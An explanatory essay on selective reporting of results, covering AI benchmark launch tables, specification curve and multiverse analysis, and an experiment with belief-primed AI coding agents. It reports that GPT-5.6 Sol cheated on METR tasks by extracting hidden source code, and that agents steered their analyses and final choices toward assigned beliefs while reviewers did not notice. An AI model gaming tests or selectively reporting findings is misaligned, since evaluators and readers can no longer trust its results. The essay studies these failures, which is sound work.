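A developer can have good reasons to drop a test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. But Indian models have their strongest results on these two tests, and a buyer cannot compare those results with scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude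 Opus 5. The paper warns that a score may also be missing because of cost or marketing.

Some missing scores are harder to explain by tests having become too easy. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% included no multilingual test. Across all pairings of these models with the available multilingual datasets, 93% had no reported score. Developers almost entirely ignored tests written by native speakers, such as AfroBench. They may have left out poor results, or they may have had little interest in multilingual testing.

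### Sixty-four attempts against one

Two companies can report scores on the same test but calculate them differently. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, in which two versions of its new Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Grok's top scores used a method called cons@64, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. The chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. Data Phoenix (2025) gives the following figures.

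| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not in the chart |

With one attempt each, the order is reversed and OpenAI's model comes first.

Taking the most common of 64 answers can help a great deal. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always be the most common. This is a legitimate way to use a model, though it takes about 64 times as much computing as a single answer. The fault was in using it for only one side of the comparison.

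xAI had less need of it than the chart suggests. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on three other tests (AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench) in its usual mode, without the extra attempts. The company's practice may also have improved. A blog post from August 2026, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, describes xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, in which competitors had the best score on seven of the ten tests.

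### One model, two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published that figure alongside a second score of 62.7%. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. The scores below are from the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

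| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch table gives each model's best score at any effort level. This raises the reported score very little in the Provider Adapter harness, where all six scores are within about three points of each other. In the standard harness, the scores at the best and worst settings are 45 points apart.

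OpenAI had explained its preference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model must work out the game again each time. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest moves. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, a step called compaction. With both settings on, the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a test should run a model with the settings that customers use.

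ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It thinks scores from the two harnesses measure different things and will publish both, clearly labelled.

Either harness is defensible, but a comparison has to use the same one for every model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote explained that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair of scores. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. If OpenAI's settings had tripled Sol's score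 on these games as they did on the public ones, Sol would have scored a little over 20%, compared with Astra's 99.9%.

Rival models might gain as much from a harness designed for them. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level.

Some of OpenAI's other numbers changed after publication. TNW, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, lists five altered measures. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and a competitor's score on a hard mathematics test dropped from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most tests vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said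 that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed when they revise a score. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI, since two scores for Anthropic's models went up.

OpenAI's table also includes tests that Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. So the main fault in the ARC-AGI-3 row was that it mixed results from different harnesses, and a reader who found the footnote had a clue to this.

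### Three time horizons

Evaluators also have to make such choices, and they can report the result of each one. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

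| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it could have published 11.3 hours and truthfully said it had followed its usual method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone promoting the model could have quoted 270 hours, almost seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts, which sounds neutral, left no data for several of the longest tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

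METR printed all three estimates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule, and said that none was a robust measurement of what the model can do. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks. Readers can't treat the report as fully independent, because OpenAI supplied some of those other scores and had the right to approve the text before publication. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

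### Detecting a selected score

A fixed list of tests makes it harder to choose favourable ones. Researchers who claim an improvement in time-series classification can report results on the whole UCR archive, and readers will notice if any are missing. But fixed lists go out of date, as MMLU has, and developers can train their models to do well on them. Whoever draws up the list also decides which abilities count. A fixed list doesn't control the settings or the number of variants either, so developers could still choose their best result on the Arena even though it gave every model the same test.

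Outside evaluators can rerun a test under conditions that the developer did not choose. Epoch AI, a research group, checks developers' scores on GPQA Diamond against its own standardised runs. Such checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) assembled public results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of them. Readers often can't repeat the tests, because 96.5% of the results were published without at least one basic setting. Outside evaluators also need to choose harnesses carefully, since a standard one can understate what a model does in normal use.

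It is easier to publish tables that show which scores are missing. OpenAI's launch table prints a dash for each missing score, and the ARC-AGI-3 row has dashes for three of the four competing models. Willison notes that one of the three, Claude Fable 5, had no published result at the time. A dash doesn't show why a score is missing, but it keeps readers from assuming that the new model beat all its competitors. A table that covered every model on a fixed list would also show when a developer reported a test for one model and dropped it for the next.

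*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) suggests grouping leaderboard results by model and harness, which would have separated Astra's 99.9% from Sol's 7.8%. It also cautions that a researcher can disclose every setting and still choose the wrong baseline.

None of these tables would reveal 26 unpublished variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, knows how many models each developer has tested, but its policy does not commit it to publishing the number. If it published that number beside each preliminary score, readers could estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

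## The hurricane-names study and running every defensible analysis

Outsiders cannot count the private tests behind a leaderboard score, but when a dataset is public, they can run every defensible analysis themselves, without the author's records, and see how unusual the published one is. One of the first claims checked this way was about hurricanes.

*Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes* (Jung, Shavitt and colleagues, 2014) reported that hurricanes with feminine names had caused significantly more deaths in the United States than those with masculine names. The paper attributed the difference to gender stereotypes. In its laboratory experiments, a hurricane's name affected how severe people expected it to be, and so how ready they were to protect themselves. *Do female hurricanes really kill more people than male ones?* (Yong, 2014) quotes the paper's claim that renaming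 a severe hurricane from Charley to Eloise "could nearly triple its death toll".

### Ninety-four hurricanes

The data covered 94 hurricanes that hit the United States between 1950 and 2012. Jung and colleagues first ran the analysis with the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), then dropped both because their statistical model fitted badly with them in. Both names are female, so the decision doesn't look self-serving, but other researchers could reasonably have kept one or both.

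Nine people rated how feminine each hurricane's name was on a scale from 1 to 11. Jung and colleagues then tested for an interaction between the name's femininity and the property damage the hurricane caused. Their hypothesis also suggests a simpler test of whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people on average. *Female hurricane names*, a physicist's blog post, complains that Jung and colleagues kept trying until they found something interesting, but credits them for saying so. A reasonable argument for testing the interaction is that people who fail to prepare for a harmless storm will probably survive it.

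The period they studied is a bigger problem. All hurricanes had female names from 1953 to 1978, and male and female names have alternated only since 1979. Mind Matters (2020) points out that hurricanes were also deadlier in the earlier period, so female names would be associated with more deaths even if names made no difference. According to Snopes, Jung and colleagues replied that the number of years since a hurricane did not predict its death toll, and that the 54 hurricanes since 1979 were too few to produce a significant interaction. Their second point is fair, because standard errors are about 30% larger with 54 storms than with 92. Even if the effect were real, a z of 2.5 in the full data would fall to about 1.9, just short of significance. But that means the evidence comes largely from years when no hurricane had a man's name.

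A few storms also had a large influence. According to a published response quoted by Snopes, Diane, Camille, Agnes and Sandy caused 732 of the 1,900 deaths in the study. Including them raises the average toll of female-named storms by 85%, to 23.5. Three of the four struck before 1979.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper, later published four critical letters. In two, critics objected to including storms with more than 100 deaths. In one, they argued that the model should include an interaction between a storm's intensity and its damage, and in another, that it should leave damage out. A reader without statistical training had little hope of deciding who was right.

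### 1,728 versions of one study

In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed running all the reasonable specifications instead of arguing over one at a time. They call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. The logarithms of x + 1 and x + 1.1, for instance, count as one choice. They give their reasons for each option in the hurricane study in a supplement to the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020).

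| Decision | Original choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Deadliest storms to drop | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Costliest storms to drop | 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Measure of femininity | Rating from 1 to 11 | Rating, or simply male or female |
| Measure of damage | Dollars | Dollars or their logarithm |
| Statistical model | Negative binomial regression | Negative binomial, or linear regression on log(deaths + 1) |
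| Effect to test | Interaction with damage, allowing for one with air pressure | Five versions of the interaction, or the average effect |
| Control for time | None | None, the year, or whether the storm came after 1979 |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 1,728 specifications. (The supplement lists only six combinations of dropped storms, which would give 864. The total requires all twelve.)

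Most of these options are easy to defend. Negative binomial regression is a standard model for counts that vary a great deal, but a well-known paper on disaster deaths used linear regression on the logarithm of deaths. A few storms caused most of the damage, and taking the logarithm of damage reduces their influence. Simonsohn and colleagues also asked 32 people online to rate the femininity of the names again. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.98 across all names, but at only 0.67 among male names and 0.83 among female names. The scale may therefore add a good deal of noise to a simple division into male and female.

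The next step is to run every specification, sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve. Below each estimate, a column of dots marks the choices that produced it, so a reader can see which choices go with high or low estimates.

The estimated effect of a feminine hurricane name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the direction that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates did not control for time, compared with about a fifth of those near the median. The specifications with the highest estimates also tended not to control for it.

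The curve removes the need to settle the dispute between the four letters. Even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the result non-significant. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters that each made the effect disappear and 37 replies that each restored it.

### Shuffling the names

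It is hard to tell whether 37 significant results out of 1,728 is a lot. If every test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, data with no effect would produce about 86 on average. But the specifications overlap heavily and some of the models may have a different false-positive rate, so no simple formula gives the range to expect.

Simonsohn and colleagues found the range by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which broke any link between names and deaths but left everything else in the data unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and repeated the process 500 times. The p-value for the whole curve is the share of shuffled datasets with a result at least as extreme as the real one. Rahmstorf and colleagues similarly counted how often steady warming plus noise would produce an apparent pause somewhere in the record.

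| Summary of the curve | Real names | Shuffled datasets at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 extra deaths | 46% |
| Estimates in the predicted direction | 1,704 of 1,728 | 16% |
| Significant estimates in that direction | 37 of 1,728 | 85% |

These figures come from the 2015 version. The second row shows why agreement between specifications can be misleading. Nearly 99% of the estimates pointed the same way, but random names produced agreement at least as strong in about one dataset in six. Most sets of random names also gave at least as many significant results as the real names did.

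The 2020 version adds a test of the combined evidence, using a method named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer. It converts the p-value of each specification into a z-score and calculates

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k.

If the k results were independent and there were no effect, Z would follow a standard normal distribution. When specifications overlap, Z can be far too large. For example, a single analysis with an unremarkable z of 1, copied 1,728 times, would give a Z of about 42. The remedy is again to compare the real Z with its values in resampled data, where the overlap inflates Z just as much.

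Simonsohn and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data in which five measures were noisy versions of the same underlying cause. The data violated the regression's assumptions, so each regression alone gave a false positive over 40% of the time when there was no effect. All three joint tests kept that rate at or slightly above 5%. When there was an effect, the combined test was the most likely to detect it.

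Shuffling the names assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which was plainly untrue before 1979. Jung and colleagues' result failed the test even though this assumption probably made it too easy to pass, because the deadlier early years go with female names in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

The method can also support a finding. In a field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively Black names. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications on the data. The median estimate was that résumés with Black names received 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks, and 85 of the 90 results were significant. Fewer than one in 500 shuffled datasets had a median effect that large, and fewer than one in 500 had that many significant results. The evidence was weaker for the experiment's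 second conclusion, that a better résumé helped applicants with Black names less. Only 13 of the 90 results were significant, and the conclusion passed only the test based on the median.

### A multiverse of datasets

Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel proposed a closely related method, multiverse analysis, in 2016. They observed that researchers partly construct their data when they exclude people, combine answers or divide a scale into groups. Each combination of these choices produces a different dataset, and a multiverse analysis runs the same test on every one of these datasets.

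Their example was the study by Durante and colleagues of fertility, religion and voting, which Gelman and Loken had used to illustrate forking paths. The study had reported that at peak fertility, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. Steegen and her co-authors took most of their alternative definitions from other papers by Durante's group, which made them hard for the group to reject as unreasonable. They found five ways to define high and low fertility, two to estimate the next period, three to classify relationships, three to exclude irregular cycles and two to handle women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 180 combinations, or 120 after removing those with contradictory choices. In the first of the two studies, the published result for religiosity had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 resulting datasets gave a significant result.

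The original multiverse varied the data and kept the statistical model fixed. It displayed the p-values in a histogram and offered no test of the whole set. Specification curve analysis also varies the model, shows the size of each effect and provides a joint test. Researchers now often use the two names interchangeably. Multiverses have grown well beyond 120 analyses, and Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman mention some with billions in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*

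They also point out that correcting for multiple tests requires a record of the tests that researchers ran, or a guess at those they would have run on different data. A multiverse requires neither, so an outsider can apply it to a paper whose authors kept no record or won't share it.

### Windows, subgroups and baselines in one grid

A time window, a subgroup and a baseline can each be a row of options in the same grid.

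| Choice | Study | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Hurricane names | All storms since 1950, or only those since 1979 |
| Subgroup | Names on résumés | Everyone, men only, or women only |
| Baseline | Fertility and religion | Cycle days 17–25, 17–27 or 18–25, or all days outside the fertile period |

The last two rows come from real grids, but the first does not, because Simonsohn and colleagues controlled for the period after 1979 but never analysed those years alone. They admit that nobody thinks of every option in one sitting, and that a researcher might remember one too late, such as the length of a time window.

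Considering the choices together matters because each one multiplies the number of possible analyses. Wu and colleagues' search through Giuliani's adoption figures varied only the dates. InterMune's eleven primary and secondary endpoints could have been combined with four groups of patients to give 44 analyses, even without moving the boundary between mild and severe disease, and the press release featured one of them.

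### Screen time and teenagers

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied the method to the public debate over whether digital technology makes teenagers unhappy. Much of the evidence came from surveys so large that even tiny associations are statistically significant, such as a correlation of about 0.006 with 100,000 respondents. The surveys also offer many measures of both technology use and well-being, so a researcher could choose measures that support either alarm or reassurance.

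Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on three such datasets and concluded that the association was negative but small. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. This was a strong response to claims based on a few selected correlations.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues were not persuaded, and in 2022 they published their own specification curve analysis of the same datasets, rejecting some of Orben and Przybylski's choices. They looked at social media separately from other technology, and at girls separately from boys. They found a substantial negative association for girls and social media.

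Both results can be correct. Suppose a grid has equal numbers of specifications for girls' social media use, boys' social media use, girls' television and boys' television, and that only the first correlates with well-being, at −0.2. The median will be close to zero. That describes technology in general fairly well, but it would be a poor basis for telling parents that social media is harmless to their daughters. But a researcher who looks through all four groups and reports the worst one is doing what InterMune did, unless there was a reason to single out that group beforehand. Neither curve shows whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use it more, because rerunning a correlation thousands of times does not reveal its cause.

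The dispute at least became more specific once both sides had published grids, because they could then argue about whether social media and television belong in the same grid.

### When the analyses answer different questions

In 2021, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued more generally that many grids mix analyses that are not equivalent. They said one analysis may measure the same thing less accurately than another, estimate a different effect, or be less precise, for example because it uses fewer people. A bad measure weakens the association it is supposed to detect, so adding several bad measures to a grid can make a real effect look fragile.

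Choosing control variables causes the most trouble. If social media harms teenagers by keeping them awake, an analysis that controls for sleep will remove that harm from the estimate. If poor sleep instead makes teenagers both unhappy and more likely to be on their phones, leaving sleep out will exaggerate the harm. The two analyses rest on different assumptions about causes. At most one of them estimates the effect that parents care about, and a researcher who includes both in the grid hasn't decided which.

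Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating choices as interchangeable only when there is a good reason to think they are. If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it alone, and if they are unsure, they should build separate multiverses. Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible but expect uncertainty to be common in social science. Readers would then have several multiverses to interpret instead of one. They also worry that researchers could decide which choices are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result.

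In political science, a 2025 multiverse analysis by Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas found that results varied greatly between models. Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it and found that much of the variation came from models that made no sense once she had specified exactly what she wanted to estimate. She concluded that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions.

The hurricane grid has this fault to some extent, since an average effect and an interaction with damage are different quantities. The grid also weights them by accident, according to how many options it lists for each. Five of the six options for the effect to test are interactions, so 1,440 specifications test an interaction and only 288 test the average effect. If Simonsohn and colleagues had listed one interaction instead of five, half the specifications would have tested the average effect, and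 the median might have changed.

Readers may take the most common result in a grid of analyses for the most probable one. Brian Hall and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability" in their survey of multiverse charts. The number of analyses that agree depends on how many variants the researchers listed, so it doesn't measure how likely the result is to be true.

Whether this matters depends on what the grid is for. Rohrer and colleagues think that a multiverse works best as criticism. A critic who wants to show that Jung and colleagues could have reached a different result needs only analyses that researchers in their position might plausibly have run, even if some are worse than others. Supporting a positive claim requires more. In a 2017 study of birth order and personality, Rohrer and two co-authors used a specification curve to argue that birth order hardly matters. For almost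 all the traits they examined, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. This argument is persuasive only to readers who accept the measures as adequate. Estimating an effect is harder still, because all the analyses must estimate the same quantity.

### Cherry-picking the grid

A list of specifications can be chosen to mislead, just as a single specification can. Suppose ten good analyses all detect a real effect, and a critic adds ninety poor ones that give a significant result only 5% of the time. The share of significant results falls from 100% to about 15%, and the critic can truthfully say that the finding fails in most analyses. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019) makes a similar point about replication studies, where choices of design and analysis can also produce a misleading negative result. A supporter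 can do the reverse by listing many small variations of the one model that works. Researchers might also run a multiverse analysis, dislike the result and leave it out of the paper.

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists, and don't think anyone can or should eliminate judgement. They argue that manipulating a whole family of analyses without readers noticing is harder than picking a single result. Readers who know the field can spot a missing option in the plot, and critics can add it and run the grid again. They also suggest that researchers preregister the grid, so that nobody can adjust its rows to suit the result. The grid can then show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis. Researchers can't learn this from an ordinary preregistered plan, because it commits them to one analysis when others may be equally valid.

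Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, recommend both preregistering a preferred analysis and openly reporting the multiverse around it. They reanalysed ten large replication projects in psychology, most of which had found no significant effect on average. They calculated what the project teams, who had fixed their methods in advance, could have reported if they had been free to choose. There were typically thousands of possible results per study. In about 30% of the 294 studies, at least one of these was significant in the expected direction. If there were no real effect, a single planned test would give such a result 2.5% of the time. Freedom to choose therefore greatly increased the chance of a publishable result, but in most studies none of the possible analyses would have produced one.

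The original joint test can show that a curve as a whole is unlikely if there is no effect, but not which specifications to believe. Newer methods address this gap. One of them, PIMA (post-selection inference in multiverse analysis), published in 2024, gives each specification a p-value corrected for the entire grid. It repeatedly generates a grid of results as they would look with no effect and compares each real result with the most extreme one in each generated grid. Researchers can therefore look at all the results, pick one they like and still have a valid test of it. The correction doesn't cover analyses they ran but left out of the grid, and it can't fix a specification that tests the wrong question.

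A grid also can't make up for limited data. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found that the same analytic choice often raised the effect in one sample and lowered it in another, even though the laboratories followed identical protocols. The pattern of dots under a specification curve may therefore be partly due to chance in the sample. All 1,728 analyses of hurricane names use the same few dozen storms, and the best way to learn more is to study other storms. Mind Matters describes a retest on a wider set of storms from after 1978, which found no consistent link between names and deaths.

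## AI analysts with opposite beliefs and one immigration dataset

Simonsohn and colleagues had to think up the options for their hurricane grid themselves. Another way to find out which analyses researchers might run is to give many researchers the same data and question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, testing the long-disputed claim that immigration reduces public support for the welfare state.

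Breznau and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which has asked people in dozens of countries whether the government should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing. Breznau and colleagues describe the teams' estimates of immigration's effect on support for such policies as ranging from large and negative to large and positive. They recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

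### Did the results follow the researchers' views?

Before the teams analysed anything, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to compare 71 of the teams, which produced 1,253 estimates. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that support for social programmes rises with immigration. Adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline widened the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008).

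The 2022 analysis had found no such link. Borjas and Breznau say this is because it controlled for the kind of model each team used. If researchers' views affect their results through the choice of model, controlling for that choice removes the effect. Five choices together accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net migration per year)
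- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, and the link between teams' ideology and their estimates may not be real. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but traced the result to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Those estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and the effect of ideology was no longer significant when they were included.

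A Substack post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains how the exclusion happened. Borjas and Breznau's regression had a separate term for each mix of disciplines. Four teams had a mix that no other team shared, so those terms absorbed their results and left nothing to compare with other teams. The post also quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's objection that a link that appears only after adjustment needs a theoretical justification. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines differ in both methods and politics, which is a reason to adjust for discipline but doesn't explain why the adjustment should make the gap two and a half times as large.

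### Assigning the beliefs

Borjas and Breznau could not choose what the researchers believed, but an experimenter can give an AI coding agent a set of opinions in its instructions. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the output. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the immigration data to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6.

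Half the agents received a paragraph describing a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermined support for redistribution. The other half received one describing a scientist who wanted the laws relaxed and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. Both paragraphs ended by telling the agents to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment", and neither asked for a particular result.

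Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could use its earlier results to plan the next round. It then chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. There were twenty agents with each belief.

The pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. The average gap between them was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing beliefs. A gap of 0.028 means that for every extra percentage point of immigrants, the two sides' estimates of the change in support differ by 2.8 percentage points.

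The human side of that comparison is weaker than the AI side. Miao and colleagues labelled 42 human teams as pro- or anti-immigration by whether the teams believed the hypothesis that immigration erodes support for welfare, not by their views on immigration law. Somebody can believe the hypothesis and still favour immigration. A reader commenting under *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* says that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it erodes that support. So 72% is not a good measure of how well the agents imitate human ideology, but it does show that a paragraph of opinion changed the agents' results by an amount that would matter in this field.

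Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed, by 0.008 on average. Both sides had identical data in the original experiment and in this one, so the disagreement in each must have come from the agents' choices. The shuffled data also show that agents can find support for either belief when neither is right.

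The pattern was the same for three other questions. Agents told that coffee is good for people reported more positive effects on health than agents told that it is bad. Agents told that social media harms teenagers, or that gut bacteria affect body weight, reported larger effects than sceptical agents. The gap on the immigration question also appeared with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity every agent had to estimate. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

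### From the first round to the final choice

Human researchers rarely record the specifications they try and discard. The agents logged all of theirs, so Miao and colleagues could see when the two sides diverged. In the first round their average results were almost the same on all four questions. The gap widened over the next nine rounds, and the finding each agent finally chose was closer to its assigned belief than its average result in round ten. The final gap is therefore the sum of three parts:

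final gap = gap in round 1 + change from round 1 to round 10 + change from round 10 to the final choice.

Miao and colleagues call the second part exploration and the third selection. Both were substantial for every question. The line between the two is partly a convention, because an agent could choose its main finding from any round. But the first part was close to zero, so the beliefs had little effect until the agents had seen some results.

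In the specifications the agents logged, measuring immigration as a stock cut the odds of a positive estimate by 89%, while measuring it as a flow raised them about fivefold. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using a flow in a specification as anti-immigration agents, and 38% lower odds of using a stock. Stocks and flows arguably answer different questions, since a country can have many long-settled immigrants and few new arrivals. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation for the gap between the two groups, because a gap remained when every agent had to use the stock.

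Sometimes the agents treated the same result differently. Two ran a simple regression and got essentially identical negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates as showing that immigration reduced support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself over time.

That objection is reasonable, and it didn't help the agent's side, since comparing countries only with themselves made a positive estimate less likely across all the agents' specifications. The bias was in when the agent raised the objection. An agent that looks for faults only in unwelcome results will tend to end up with welcome ones, even if every fault it finds is real.

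### What the reviewers could see

Another AI agent first checked each main finding for errors and repaired the statistical inference where necessary. A reviewer running on a different model, GPT-5.4, then read a summary of the analysis and decided whether it had a methodological error too serious for readers to trust the estimate. Of the 160 reports on the four questions, 137 (86%) passed, and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. All the gaps above come from reports that passed.

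People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 of the reports by the same standard, without knowing that an AI had written them. Three people read each report, and 31 of the 40 (78%) were passed by at least two of their three readers.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing findings came from methodologically sound analyses. Individual reviewers failed 31% of the reports on average, more than the majority votes did, and they often disagreed about which ones to fail. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. But two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree on about 70% of them. Unless the AI's pass rate was very different in this sample, its verdicts are a poor guide to which reports the human experts would have rejected.

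This weakens the claim that the surviving analyses were sound, but supports the claim that reviewers can't detect selection from a finished report. The reviewers read about one specification and had no way of knowing about the other 99.

### The m-value

A p-value takes the analysis as fixed. Miao and colleagues propose a second number, the m-value (short for multiverse value), which takes the data as fixed instead and measures how unusual a result is among those that other acceptable analyses give. Let t be the reported result, usually a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error), and let T be the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random. The two-sided m-value is

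m = 2 × min(share of analyses with T ≤ t, share of analyses with T ≥ t).

A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1, and one at either end has an m-value near 0. If researchers reported analyses drawn at random from the same distribution, 5% of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues estimate those shares with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They ran 20 agents with each of the two beliefs and 20 with no stated belief, and kept every specification instead of only the final choices. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the AI review. Sorting their estimates by size gives a specification curve that nobody had to design by hand. The set cost about $100 to produce, and researchers can compare any number of reports on the same question against it.

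One human team reported a strongly negative effect, with a coefficient of −0.35 and a z-score of −12.2. The p-value for such a z-score is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴, so with that analysis, chance in the data is not a serious explanation. The m-value was 0.03. Halving it gives the share of agent analyses with a z-score of −12.2 or lower, which is about 1.5%, or some 66 of the 4,392. (Miao and colleagues write that about 3% were at least this extreme, but that figure includes the doubling.)

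The middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and any reported z-score outside that range has an m-value below 0.05. The range extends further below zero than above it because 71% of the agents' estimates were negative. A z-score of 3 would therefore count as extreme while −5 would not, even though −5 is much stronger evidence against a zero effect.

The range of estimates was also about 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval from a single analysis. A reader who saw only one paper's confidence interval would have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

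### Were the human teams selective?

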